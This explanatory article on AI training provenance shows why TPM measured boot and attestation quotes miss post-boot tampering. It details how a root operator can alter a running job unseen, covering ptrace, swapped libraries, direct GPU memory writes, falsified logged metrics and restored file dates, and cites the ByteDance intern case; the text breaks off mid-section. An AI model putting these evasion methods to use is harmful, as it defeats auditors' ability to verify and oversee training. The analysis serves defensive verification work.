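# Privileged Operator Tampering with AI Training That Measured Boot Cannot Detect

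## What does measured boot record, and why does it stop at boot?

Measured boot records which software a computer started with, so that someone elsewhere can check it later. Each stage of the start-up process computes a hash of the next stage and records it in a security chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), before running that stage. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. The TPM can sign the hashes it holds, which makes it useful for attestation, the process of giving a remote party signed evidence of what a machine is running. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, has published TPM specifications since the early 2000s, and virtually every enterprise laptop and server now ships with a TPM, according to Unmitigated Risk's April 2026 blog post *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted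 Your Server*.

This kind of evidence is appealing for AI training because outsiders often want to know how a model was made and have little to go on. A provenance claim is a statement about how a model was made, such as what data and code were used or how much computing it took. The prover is the party that trained the model and makes the claim. The verifier is the party that checks it, perhaps a regulator, an auditor or a customer. The operator is any person or program with root (administrator) rights on the training machine. The operator usually works for the prover, but an intruder who has gained root is also an operator. An operator can alter a training run after the machine has booted, and the boot record will not show the change.

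### A training run, and an example

A training run includes data and changing state as well as code. The training program reads batches of data, runs the model on them, computes how wrong the outputs were, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The optimizer is the rule that makes the adjustment, and it usually keeps state of its own, such as running averages of recent adjustments for every weight. From time to time the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer's state, from which training can resume after a crash. At any moment some of the run is in files on disk, some in the memory of an ordinary process and much of it in GPU memory, and all of it is loaded or created after the machine has booted.

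Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model with openly published weights, meaning it trains the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, to answer questions about insurance claims. The job runs on one server with eight GPUs and takes 30 hours and 6,000 optimizer steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The company tells an auditor that the finished model came only from a named base model, a named dataset and a published training script. The auditor requests a quote, a signed statement of what the server's TPM registers hold, an hour before the job starts and another an hour after it ends. The server does not restart in between. Both quotes show the same register values, which match firmware, a bootloader and a kernel that the auditor has already approved.

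Here the company is the prover, the auditor is the verifier, and the company's system administrator is the operator. How much the auditor can conclude about the 30 hours between the quotes depends on what went into those registers and when.

### From power-on to the signed quote

When the server powers on, it first runs a small piece of code that nobody can alter in ordinary use. That code hashes the next part of the firmware and sends the hash to the TPM before passing control to that part. The firmware does the same to the bootloader, and the bootloader to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each stage's hash of the next is called a measurement. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) calls this process trusted boot, an older name that still appears in the literature.

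The TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Different registers serve different parts of the start-up. In the allocation that Han, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *A Bad Dream*, summarise, register 0 covers the firmware, register 4 the boot manager and bootloader, and register 7 the Secure Boot policy, while registers 8 to 15 belong to the operating system. No software can write a value of its choosing into one of these registers. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register, an operation with a one-line definition:

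PCR_new = H(PCR_old || measurement)

H is the hash function, and the double bar means joining two values end to end. The TPM appends the new measurement to the register's old content, hashes the pair and overwrites the register with the result. Apart from extending, the only way to change a boot register is to restart the machine, which sets it back to its starting value, though researchers have found flaws that break this rule on particular machines. Sailer and colleagues used the SHA-1 hash function and later TPMs use stronger ones, but the operation has not changed. *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations* (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula.

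A toy hash makes the chain easy to follow by hand. Let every measurement be a two-digit number. To extend the register, write its old value and the new measurement side by side as one four-digit number, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Three events then go like this, all in one register for simplicity:

| Event | Measurement | Joined number | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | none | none | 00 |
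| Firmware | 17 | 0017 | 17 |
| Bootloader | 42 | 1742 | 93 |
| Kernel | 58 | 9358 | 46 |

The register ends at 46. If a slight change to the bootloader makes its measurement 43, the register goes to 94 after the bootloader and ends at 49, even though the firmware and kernel are unchanged. The original three measurements give 78 if the kernel comes before the bootloader. One small number therefore depends on every event and on their order.

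The toy hash function is easy to defeat. On the machine with the altered bootloader, the register holds 49. Extending it with 93 gives 4993, which leaves a remainder of 46, the same as on a clean machine, so the evidence of the altered bootloader is gone. Anyone can find that 93 with a minute's arithmetic. With SHA-256, a hash function in common use, no published method finds the corresponding value without trying on the order of 2^256 candidates, which nobody can do. Sailer and colleagues rely on this property in their design. A corrupted system can keep extending the register with any values it chooses, but it cannot make the register match a clean system's. Each stage also records the next one's hash before running it, so malicious boot software gets control only after its own hash is in the chain.

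Nobody can work out from a final register value what was measured, because the hash can't be reversed. So the firmware and bootloader also write an event log, with one entry per measurement that names the register, gives the hash and describes the event. The log is stored outside the TPM, and anyone with sufficient access can edit it. To detect edits, the verifier replays the log. It starts from zero, performs every extend in the list and checks that the result equals the value the TPM signed. In the example, a log with the entries 17, 42 and 58 replays to 46. If the operator deletes or changes an entry, the replay gives a different number.

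The replay protects only part of the log. Unmitigated Risk points out that the hash chain does not cover event types and descriptions, so someone can rewrite the words "approved bootloader" next to a hash without changing the register. A careful verifier therefore relies on the hash. This requires knowing which hashes are good, and no public database of them exists. The blog counts 72 valid combinations for a single hardware model in a fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three initial file systems. Most organisations record values from machines they already trust. Establishing good values is tedious for an auditor and occasionally impossible, because some hardware makers do not document what they measure.

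To get a quote, the auditor sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce. The TPM signs the register values and the nonce with a private key that never leaves the chip in readable form, and the server returns the signed quote with the log. In the protocol of Sailer and colleagues, the verifier then looks up a certificate that ties the key to one particular TPM, checks the signature and the nonce, and replays the log. An old quote fails because it has the wrong nonce, an altered log fails because it does not replay to the signed value, and a quote from a different, clean machine fails because it carries another chip's signature.

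Measured boot depends on trust in whatever runs first, because a TPM passively hashes the data it receives. *Attestation Security*, part of the documentation for the open-source attestation system Keylime, states that nothing in the TPM's operation ensures that the log entries describe what really happened at boot, so the verifier has to trust the firmware and bootloader to record accurate measurements. *Roots of Trust are difficult* (mjg59, 2023) explains that, for this trust to be justified, the hardware itself must measure whether it checks firmware signatures and which signing keys it accepts before any replaceable code runs. Otherwise, malicious firmware can supply a false measurement. From public documentation, mjg59 found that Intel's Boot Guard does this but found no evidence that AMD's equivalent did.

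Suppose the auditor in the example has overcome all of these difficulties. The firmware is trustworthy, the reference values are right and the chip is genuine, which is harder to establish on a rented virtual machine whose TPM is itself software. The two quotes then prove what measured boot can prove. As Thomas and colleagues describe it, the chain unambiguously reflects the sequence of software images that controlled the machine in its early boot phases.

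### Secure Boot blocks, measured boot records

Many servers also use Secure Boot, which people often confuse with measured boot. Secure Boot checks each component's digital signature and runs the component only if the signature is valid. Measured boot records a hash of each component but doesn't block any, so a machine with malicious firmware, an obsolete bootloader or a custom kernel will still start. Someone else must then use the hashes to judge whether the components are acceptable.

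Sailer and colleagues preferred recording software to blocking it because remote parties can disagree about which software is acceptable. A bank and a bookshop's customer may have different standards for the same server, but the server can enforce only one standard at start-up. If remote parties could dictate what a machine was allowed to boot, they could also stop it from booting at all. Recording everything and letting each verifier apply its own policy avoids both problems.

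Secure Boot in turn gives a remote party no evidence to examine. If an outsider asks the operating system whether the machine enforced its signature checks, the answer comes from the software under suspicion. mjg59 concludes that signature checking alone cannot prove the checks were enforced, and that the proof has to come from a component the operating system cannot manipulate. This component is usually a TPM holding boot measurements, including the Secure Boot settings.

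Measured boot can also expose an attack that Secure Boot allows. An attacker can replace a current bootloader with an older, vulnerable version that still carries a valid vendor signature. Secure Boot accepts it because the signature is genuine, and vendors cannot easily revoke a signing key without leaving many machines unable to start. Keylime reports that such attacks have succeeded and have been hard to remedy. Measured boot also lets the old bootloader run, but the register ends at 49 instead of the 46 the auditor expected. The boot record is therefore worth checking even on machines that enforce signatures.

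Secure Boot checks a component when control passes to it, and measured boot hashes it at the same point. Neither checks the component again once it is running, so they have the same limitation for a training run. A root account is an ordinary feature of a properly signed and measured Linux kernel, so a machine can pass both tests with an administrator logged in.

### What was loaded and what is running

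In 2004, Sailer and colleagues found that the Trusted Computing Group's process measured only as far as the bootloader. It was practical to stop about there because firmware, bootloader and kernel start one after another in a fairly fixed order, whereas a running operating system loads modules, programs, libraries and scripts almost continuously and in an order that looks random from outside. Sailer and colleagues continued measurement into the running system by modifying the Linux kernel to hash executable files as they loaded, keep the hashes in a list and extend a TPM register with each new one. The lists were short enough to use, with about 500 entries on an author's workstation and about 250 on a typical web server.

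They tested the system with a rootkit, a package of malicious programs that helps an intruder keep control of a machine. The rootkit replaced the program that writes the system's logs with a doctored copy. When the copy ran, a new entry appeared in the list with the same program name but a different hash, and any verifier holding the correct hash would have detected the mismatch. The test is convincing for attacks in which the malicious code arrives as a file and the kernel hashes that file as it loads into memory.

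Linux now includes a descendant of this system, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which records files when programs access them. It does not record later writes to the memory that holds their contents, so it misses an attack that changes that memory without touching the file.

*Bootstrapping Trust in Commodity Computers* (Parno, McCune and Perrig, 2010) surveys research on securely capturing the state of a computer. Much of that research relies on what the paper calls code identity, a hash of a program's binary, libraries, configuration files and initial inputs. A verifier who knows the program may be able to infer from its identity how it will behave. In the slides for their talk, Parno and colleagues note that code identity is limited to load-time guarantees. In the standard terms, a load-time guarantee covers software as it was when it entered memory, while a run-time guarantee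 would cover it as it executes. The slides list two ways to get closer to a run-time guarantee, which are rewriting a program before it loads so that it carries its own checks, or placing a measured enforcement layer underneath it. Both require someone to build and measure extra machinery that measured boot on its own doesn't include.

Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues (2008) demonstrated the gap in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*. TOCTOU stands for "time of check to time of use", a long-known class of security flaw in which something changes after a system checks it but before the system relies on it. The researchers wrote a small login program, loaded it and measured it. Then they used extra kernel code to change a single instruction in the running copy, which reversed the password test. The program now let in anyone who typed a wrong password, but the measurement in the TPM still matched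 the original program. When they unloaded the kernel code, the program's memory returned to its original state, so a later inspection would have found nothing wrong. They first did this on a desktop PC with an early TPM, then repeated it on machines with a newer version of the chip.

The chip worked correctly throughout, and the measurement it stored was accurate when the researchers took it. Bratus and colleagues make the general point that a register reflects code and data as they were when measured, not as they are when the TPM signs.

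The attacker in the 2008 login program demonstration was assumed to exploit a hole in the kernel. The operator of a GPU training server already has root rights and needs no hole, so the training case is easier for the attacker in that respect. But the demonstration may look easier than it would be now. Sailer and colleagues' system hashes kernel modules as they load, so on a machine that used it, the extra kernel code would have left an entry in the list. The change to the login program would still have left none. A verifier would have seen that an unfamiliar module had loaded and would have had to guess what it did.

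Sailer and colleagues acknowledge that anybody with root could try to alter the system through little-known interfaces that their measurement points do not cover, and they added traps for the ones they knew about. If a process tried to write directly to kernel memory, for example, the modified kernel extended the register with a random number and then discarded the number. After that, no log could replay to the register's value, so the machine failed every attestation until it restarted. This protects only the routes that the designers listed, and it depends on the kernel staying intact while a root user works on the same machine. Sailer and colleagues also assume that the kernel changes only when modules load and unload, and that a hash of some code is enough to describe its behaviour. Those assumptions were reasonable for catching outside intruders, but they are a poor fit for a verifier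 who is worried about the administrator.

Some processors can also take measurements after boot by starting a fresh, measured environment while the machine is running, a technique known as dynamic launch or late launch. Han and colleagues describe how Intel's version records its measurements in a separate group of registers, which lets a verifier partly disregard the firmware's early history. Dynamic launch still leaves the same gap as measured boot, because the hardware measures the new environment only at launch and does not measure later changes to it.

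Bratus and colleagues proposed a more direct repair, in which the processor's memory-management hardware would detect writes to any measured region and report them to the TPM. They built a software prototype that used a virtual machine monitor in place of new hardware. It enforced a rule that certain code and data must not change after loading. That rule would be useful for the training script in the example but useless for the weights, because the purpose of the job is to change them, and a legitimate run does so 6,000 times.

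Sailer and colleagues argue that measuring data that legitimately changes, such as an online bookshop's order database, does not help because the verifier cannot predict which values would show that the system is intact. The auditor of the fine-tuning job has the same problem with the model's weights. The auditor can keep the kernel's correct hash on file, but has no such hash for the weights at step 3,000 and no obvious way to get one without repeating the training. Even if a TPM could hash all of memory every second, the auditor would have nothing to compare those hashes with.

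### Why a second quote does not help

The auditor in the example took two quotes, which feels more thorough than taking one because we intuitively expect that a machine in order at both times was probably in order between them.

When the TPM receives a request for a quote, it reads its registers, attaches the nonce and signs the result. It does not hash the kernel again or read any memory outside itself. In the example, nothing extended a boot register between the two quotes, so the value was 46 both before and after the job. The quotes have different nonces, and therefore different signatures, but everything in them that concerns the software is the same. That would be true whether or not the operator had spent the 30 hours rewriting the training process in memory.

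The nonce probably leads people to think the measurement is recent. It proves only that the TPM produced the signature after the auditor sent the nonce. The hashes it signs date from the last boot, so a machine that has been up for 90 days will return a new signature over 90-day-old hashes. Taking quotes more often doesn't update the hashes, so one per minute over the 30 hours would give the auditor 1,800 signed copies of the same register value.

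Sailer and colleagues found a different weakness in attesting before and after a transaction. An attacker could compromise the machine just after the first quote, let the transaction go through, and restart the machine before the second quote. The restart clears the registers and the clean software boots again, so neither quote shows the compromise. Their remedy uses counters inside the TPM that can only go up. If the firmware increments a counter at every boot and the kernel includes its value in the measurement list, a restart changes the number. If the earlier list is an exact prefix of the later one, the verifier can be confident that both belong to a single boot.

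The auditor should do this because it rules out a restart during the job. The second quote is also somewhat useful on a host that measures files, because any program loaded during the 30 hours would appear as an extra entry. Sailer and colleagues conclude from the matching prefix that, given their assumptions, any untrusted component that might have affected the transaction would appear in the second list. This covers only components that load, because the kernel hashes each one as it loads. The altered instruction in Bratus and colleagues' login program was written directly into memory that already held an approved program, so a list of loaded files would not record it.

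Tampering with a training run can affect the model even after the operator restores the process. When Bratus and colleagues restored the login program they had altered, it would have gone back to rejecting wrong passwords. But if an operator alters a training process for an hour and then restores it, every later step builds on the weights that the altered hour produced. Even a tool that re-examines memory, such as the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer that Thomas and colleagues use to re-check a running kernel, could find nothing out of place at the end of the job while the finished model still carried the effect. Thomas and colleagues criticize mechanisms that record only at boot, in general, for missing run-time attacks, especially on systems that run for a long time between restarts. Long training jobs are this kind of workload.

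### Anyone with root can extend a register

The prover might offer to continue the record past boot. Before the fine-tuning job begins, a launch script could hash the training code and the dataset and extend one of the operating system's registers with the results. The second quote would then cover the code and dataset as well as the kernel, and the auditor could check the dataset's hash against the one the company declared.

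The offer works arithmetically. Suppose the dataset's hash is 25 in the toy scheme. Extending 46 with 25 gives 4625, which leaves a remainder of 66. The auditor receives a log with the entries 17, 42, 58 and 25, replays it and gets 66, which matches the value the TPM signed.

The auditor cannot tell who supplied the 25. The TPM does not authenticate the component that sends it a measurement, as Keylime's documentation warns, so any program with access to the chip can append an entry and the log will still match the register. An operator with root can compute the hash of the declared dataset, extend the register with it and then train on something else. The register would still end with 66 and the quote would still be valid, just as if the operator had trained on the declared data. The signature proves that the TPM received the digest, but the auditor has only the operator's word that the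 digest accurately describes the job.

Such an entry still works as a commitment. The operator cannot remove the digest from the register without a restart, and its position in the chain shows that it was added after the kernel and before the quote. Someone on that host had therefore chosen that digest by the time of the quote, and the company cannot later claim to have declared a different dataset. This might help in a dispute, but it is far from evidence that the GPUs ever processed the data.

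This problem does not affect the early part of the record in the same way. Keylime notes that forged additions to the boot log are of limited use to an attacker, because a boot event makes no sense after the log has marked the end of the boot sequence. An operator who gains root only after the kernel has started is too late to insert anything before that marker. The entries for firmware, bootloader and kernel therefore remain useful, but everything after them is in doubt.

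IMA's file measurements are harder to rely on for a provenance claim. Keylime says that a verifier cannot tell an attacker's additions to the measurement list from entries that IMA itself produced, but that this should not matter for conventional uses. This reasoning holds for an administrator who wants to catch bad files on a fleet of servers, because a bad file's hash goes into the list when the file loads, and extra entries cannot remove it. A company making a provenance claim uses the list for the opposite purpose, to show that a good file, the declared dataset or the published script, was the one in use. The auditor has to take the presence of that file's hash as proof, but anyone with root on the server can add the hash to the list.

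## What can an administrator change in a running training process?

Suppose every hash the auditor received is correct and the file on disk is the published training script. The Python interpreter reads that file when the job starts and turns it into instructions in memory. The program also reads the learning rate from a configuration file into a variable and normally never reads the file again. The job runs from memory for the rest of the 30 hours, and deleting both files would not affect it. An operator can therefore change the computation without changing either file, by altering the copy in memory or one of the thousands of other files the script depends on.

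### How one process can alter another

An operating system normally prevents one program from reading or writing another program's memory. Debuggers need an exception because programmers use them to pause a program, inspect its variables and sometimes change them. Linux provides this through an interface called ptrace. According to the Linux manual page *ptrace(2)*, it lets one process observe and control another and change its memory and processor registers (the CPU's working storage, not the TPM's registers). The debugger attaches to the target, pauses it, reads or writes values, and then detaches. The program resumes from where it stopped, using any changed values.

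There are two other ways into the same memory. Linux presents each process's memory as a special file, and a separate system call copies data from one process straight into another. The kernel applies the same kind of access check to all three:

1. Threads of the same process may always access each other.
2. Any other caller must either have the same user and group IDs as the target or hold a capability named CAP_SYS_PTRACE. Capabilities are the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority, and root on the host normally has all of them.
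3. A process can declare itself off limits to other programs of the same user, as some programs that hold passwords do. CAP_SYS_PTRACE overrides this.
4. The kernel asks any installed security modules, which can still refuse.

Root passes every step unless a security module refuses. The kernel checks who is making the request, but not whether a new value is sensible for a training run. Root needs this access for ordinary work, such as diagnosing a hung program that belongs to another user. Under step 2, the engineer who launched the job may also be able to alter it from the same account without being root. Containers, which package software with its own view of the system, offer little protection here. They may stop someone who is root only inside a container from controlling processes outside it, but the host's root can still access processes inside.

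None of this involves the TPM. The kernel is running code that the bootloader measured, for a documented purpose, so no boot register changes and even a fresh hash of the kernel would match. An operator using ptrace does not need the extra kernel code that Bratus and colleagues had to load. On a host that measures files, the measurement list might gain an entry for a debugger, but a debugger is unremarkable on a machine where people develop models.

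### Substituted libraries

The published script in the example may be only a few hundred lines long. It uses PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training neural networks, for most of the work, and PyTorch relies on compiled libraries for arithmetic and communication between GPUs. The script calls the optimizer step, but the library's code determines what that step does. An operator can replace a library file before the job starts, or make the program load a different copy.

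The kernel checks file permissions when someone writes to a library, and root normally passes this check. When the program later loads the library, a standard Linux system does not check whether the file matches the official release. The boot registers do not change, because the boot record ends with the kernel and the library loads afterwards.

IMA's file measurements can work better against a doctored library than against changes in memory. The doctored file has a different hash, which will appear in the measurement list if the policy covers the file. Much of PyTorch is Python source code, which the interpreter reads as data, so a policy that measures only executables would skip it. The auditor would also need correct hashes for every library file in the environment.

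Replacing a library with a doctored copy is probably still more practical than changing a running process, which requires the operator to find the right value among many gigabytes of memory and change it at a suitable moment. A doctored library takes effect every time the job runs, although the file has to stay on disk until the program has loaded it.

### How a changed value becomes a changed model

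In its simplest form, a training step is

w_new = w − η × g

Here w is a weight, η (eta) is the learning rate and g is the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight increased slightly. The loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are. Subtracting the gradient moves the weight in the direction that reduces the loss.

Take a model with one weight, which starts at 1, and a loss of (w − 3)²/2, which is smallest when the weight is 3. The gradient is then w − 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weight from 1 to 1.2. Now let the operator change one thing during the second step and put it back before the third:

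| Change during step 2 only | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.200 | 1.380 | 1.542 |
| Learning rate doubled | 1.200 | 1.560 | 1.704 |
| Gradient's sign reversed | 1.200 | 1.020 | 1.218 |
| Loss aims for 5 instead of 3 | 1.200 | 1.580 | 1.722 |

By the third step the program is back to its original state, but the weight is still altered. This toy model would eventually recover, because its loss has a single lowest point and the weight in every row would move towards 3. Real models have a vast number of possible end points and train for a fixed number of steps, so they may not recover. A brief change to the learning rate might produce a model with slightly different weights that performs about as well as one trained without interference. A long change to the loss is more worrying because it alters what the model learns to do.

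The optimizer's state can prolong the effect. Adam, a popular optimizer, keeps a running average of squared gradients, and with a common setting it retains 99.9% of the old average at each step. A gradient from 1,000 steps ago still has about 37% of its original weight. The fine-tuning job completes 200 steps an hour, so gradients from an altered hour would still affect the optimizer's updates five hours later.

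A job on eight GPUs usually runs as eight processes, which each work on part of the data and then average their gradients. If the operator alters the gradient in one process, the change reaches the other seven through the average, at an eighth of its strength. If the operator alters the learning rate in only one process, that process's copy of the model drifts away from the others, which is more likely to look like a fault. The weights are mostly in GPU memory, but the process directs what the GPU does with them, so the operator can influence them without writing to the GPU directly.

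An operator can make a company's claim about its training false while every hash still matches. Suppose the operator changes how the running job computes the loss, so that any record mentioning one particular insurer has zero weight. The job still reads every record in the declared dataset. It takes 6,000 steps and about 30 hours, and it writes its checkpoints on schedule. Afterwards, the script, configuration file and dataset all hash to the declared values. But the model has learned nothing from the records that mention that insurer, so the company's statement that it trained on the named dataset with the published script is false in a way that would matter to the insurer's customers.

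The random seed is a less obvious target. It is the starting value for the program's random choices, such as the order in which it shuffles the data. Changing it rarely makes a model noticeably worse, but it prevents anyone from reproducing the run from the declared seed. It would also let a company train several times and present the most flattering result as its only attempt.

Logged metrics are even easier to alter. A dashboard shows a copy of the loss that the training program writes to a file or sends to another service, and an operator can change that copy without affecting training. An operator could also double every gradient just before the optimizer uses it and leave the log showing the original values. A smooth loss curve is therefore good evidence of a healthy run only if the program that drew it reports training accurately.

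### What Yama and kernel lockdown restrict

Linux can limit debugging through a security module called Yama. According to the kernel's documentation page *Yama*, the module is meant to stop an attacker who has compromised one of a user's programs, such as a chat client, from reading secrets out of the others, such as a login session. Yama has four settings. In the table, "root" means any process with CAP_SYS_PTRACE.

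| Setting | Who may attach to another process | Can root attach? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Programs of the same user, unless the target forbids it, and root | Yes |
| 1 (default) | The target's parent or other ancestor, a process the target has named, and root | Yes |
| 2 | Root only | Yes |
| 3 | Nobody | No |

Settings 1 and 2 restrict an engineer who shares an account with the job, but not the administrator. Setting 3 restricts the administrator too, and nobody can change it back while the machine is running. It also blocks the other two routes into process memory, because they depend on the same check. It does not prevent someone from substituting a library, because that doesn't require attaching to a process.

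Someone also has to set Yama to 3, normally after the kernel has started. On an ordinary server no boot register records this choice, so the auditor's two quotes would be identical whether Yama was set to 0 or 3. The kernel enforces the setting, so an administrator who could rewrite the kernel's memory could remove the restriction.

Kernel lockdown addresses that last problem. According to the manual page *kernel_lockdown(7)*, this feature, added in Linux 5.4, is designed to prevent anyone from modifying the running kernel or reading secrets in its memory, while still allowing the kernel to load drivers. It mainly constrains root, because other users lack those powers anyway. Lockdown blocks or restricts special files that expose memory directly, facilities for inserting probes into kernel code, and several ways of configuring hardware so that a device could overwrite the kernel. It also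 stops root from starting a replacement kernel without a valid signature. The manual page adds that lockdown turns on automatically on machines that start in Secure Boot mode, though this depends on the kernel's build configuration.

Lockdown also requires every kernel module to have a valid signature, unless IMA has separately checked the file. The extra kernel code in the login program demonstration would have needed such a signature. But a signature shows only that someone with an accepted key approved the module. GPU servers need large drivers from hardware vendors, and any of these drivers could contain a flaw. A company that builds its own kernel may also hold the signing key itself.

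Lockdown protects the kernel from root, but not ordinary processes such as a training job. The restrictions listed in its manual page do not cover attaching to a process with ptrace, replacing a library, editing a configuration file or restarting the job with a different script. Some restrictions do block indirect access to the job's memory through files that expose all of memory, but under lockdown alone root can still attach to the job directly. Lockdown and Yama's setting 3 complement each other, and an administrator facing both would most likely tamper with the libraries.

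### Traces of tampering and who controls them

Interference with a process leaves traces. Attaching a debugger pauses the job, so a step that normally takes 18 seconds may take longer. The kernel also lists the debugger in the target's status while it is attached, and Linux's audit system can record the attachment if the administrator has configured it to. Lockdown logs a message whenever it refuses an operation. A substituted library has different contents and usually a new modification date, and whoever installed it probably logged in first. Interference may also make the loss curve jump.

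An operator with root access controls nearly all the records kept on the training server. They can edit or delete local logs, stop the audit service or change what it records, and set a file's modification date to any value. The usual remedy is to send log entries to a second machine as they occur. If the operator has no rights on that machine, entries that have already arrived are safe. However, the training server still produces the entries, so the operator can switch off logging before tampering. The resulting gap in the log is suspicious but proves little, because logging services also stop for ordinary reasons.

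Logs are therefore better evidence of tampering than of an honest run. An entry showing an unexplained login is worth taking seriously, although someone with root could have planted it to blame a colleague. A log with nothing unusual in it is weak evidence of an honest run, and weaker still when the prover's own staff keep it.

### The ByteDance case

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project in its commercialisation technology team (Chen, *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*). The company said the interference did not affect its commercial projects, online services or large language models. It also said that social media posts about a cluster of more than 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated.

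ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million (Mo and Goh, 2024). According to the company, Tian tampered with code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024).

The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected its claim for 8 million yuan in damages and its demand for a public apology, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The two sides describe very different conduct, and the award does not settle that technical dispute.

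In a podcast that month, Tian said he had used a program written by GPT to stop or hang another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, because that intern had been shutting down other people's work. He accepted the award and said his actions had been wrong, but denied sabotage on the scale that others described.

Former colleagues responded with a long document. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) describes its contents but stresses that it is one side's account and that Tian had not answered it. The colleagues allege that the interference began in March 2024 and affected two projects. They say they found scripts in his personal directory that reversed the direction of the optimizer's updates, enlarged gradients while reporting normal values, and made the data order impossible to reproduce. Other scripts allegedly used elevated rights to replace library files and then restored the files' original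 dates. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts for more than two months looking for what they thought were hardware or software faults. On 30 July, one of them noticed altered PyTorch code on a training machine. According to login records, only Tian and the machine's owners had logged in to it.

If the allegations are accurate, measured boot would not have shortened the search. The altered library was inside a container, which a server starts long after its kernel, so every boot register would have matched on every machine. If Tian's own version is accurate, measured boot would not have detected his actions either, because stopping a job changes nothing that the firmware, bootloader or kernel measures at start-up.

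Hashing files might have helped a great deal at ByteDance. Restoring a file's date leaves its contents changed, so a comparison with the official PyTorch release would have exposed the replaced file at once, unless the person with elevated rights had also tampered with the comparison tool. But the people examining ByteDance's machines were the ones whose work was failing, so they wanted to find the change and could read the login records themselves, whereas the auditor of the insurance model has only the records that the company chooses to hand over.

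## Can the host write directly to GPU memory?

On an ordinary server, the host can write directly to GPU memory. Most of a training run's state is stored there, and an administrator can change it without attaching to the training process or replacing a library. Recent NVIDIA server GPUs have a confidential mode that blocks this, but someone has to turn it on and check that it is on.

### What a GPU holds during training

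During training, GPU memory holds the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's state, along with intermediate results and the compiled code that does the arithmetic. Suppose the company's insurance model has three billion weights. In a common arrangement, the main items take up this much space:

| Item | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights (16-bit) | 2 | 6 GB |
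| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 6 GB |
| Master copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 | 12 GB |
| Optimizer's two running averages (32-bit) | 8 | 24 GB |

The program computes with the 16-bit weights because that is faster. It adds each update to the 32-bit master copy, where small changes don't disappear in rounding, and then overwrites the 16-bit weights from the master copy. If each of the eight processes keeps a full copy of the model, every GPU holds all 48 GB. Larger jobs split this data among their GPUs.

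The two running averages belong to AdamW, a widely used variant of the Adam optimizer. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, set out its update rule. Without a correction that matters only in the early steps, it is

m_new = β₁ × m + (1 − β₁) × g

v_new = β₂ × v + (1 − β₂) × g²

w_new = w − η × (m_new / (√v_new + ε) + λ × w)

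As before, w is a weight, g is its gradient and η is the learning rate. m is the running average of the gradient, and v is the running average of its square. β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old values fade from these averages, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Changing w in memory changes the model immediately. Changing m pushes the weight up or down over the next few steps, and changing v alters how far the weight moves at each step.

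### The windows between host and GPU

A GPU connects to the rest of the server through PCIe, the standard link for add-in hardware. When the server starts, it assigns each PCIe device one or more ranges of the host's physical addresses. The device stores the start of each range in a base address register, or BAR, and engineers also call the range itself a BAR. When the CPU writes to an address in one of these ranges, the data travels over PCIe into the GPU instead of to main memory. Some ranges map to the GPU's control and status registers, which are unrelated to the TPM's registers, and others map to the GPU's memory.

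Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined the security of NVIDIA's confidential mode in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They state that when this mode is off, system administrators on the host can freely read and modify the GPU's registers and device memory through the BARs. This access requires no software flaw, because it is how the hardware normally works.

Such a write does not affect any boot register, and IMA has nothing to hash because the write doesn't load a program or change a file. It does not pause the training process, and no debugger appears in the process's status. Error-correcting memory does not help, because it detects bits that have changed without a write, and the memory controller stores matching check bits when the host writes a new value.

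The operator's main difficulty is finding the right weight. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that NVIDIA GPUs do not reveal, even to privileged software, which physical location corresponds to an address in a program. Someone with root can probably get around this. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) patched NVIDIA's open-source driver to show where the GPU keeps its page tables, which map program addresses to physical locations.

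A patched driver is a kernel module, so IMA might record it, and kernel lockdown would block it unless it had an accepted signature. Lockdown also restricts root's direct access to PCI devices. On a host with lockdown, an operator would probably find it easier to tamper through the training process, which already has the addresses of its weights and permission to change them.

### What confidential mode blocks

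Confidential computing is hardware protection that keeps the host's administrator from reading or changing a protected virtual machine (VM) or GPU. NVIDIA introduced it for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The training job runs inside a confidential VM, whose memory the CPU protects from the host. The GPU reserves a compute protected region of its memory for the job's code and data, and a PCIe firewall blocks the host from that region.

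Data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU through a shared staging area that the host can read and overwrite. The sender therefore encrypts the data and attaches an authentication tag, a short value that only a holder of the key can compute. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the receiver recomputes the tag and reports an error if it doesn't match the one sent. Both ends also count messages, so an old message sent again fails the check. The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU because the GPU has to compute with them, so protecting them from changes by the host there depends on the firewall.

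The firewall also hides most control registers. To see how many, Gu and colleagues wrote a program to simulate a hostile administrator on an H100. It read the entire 16 MB register window, four bytes at a time, once in each mode.

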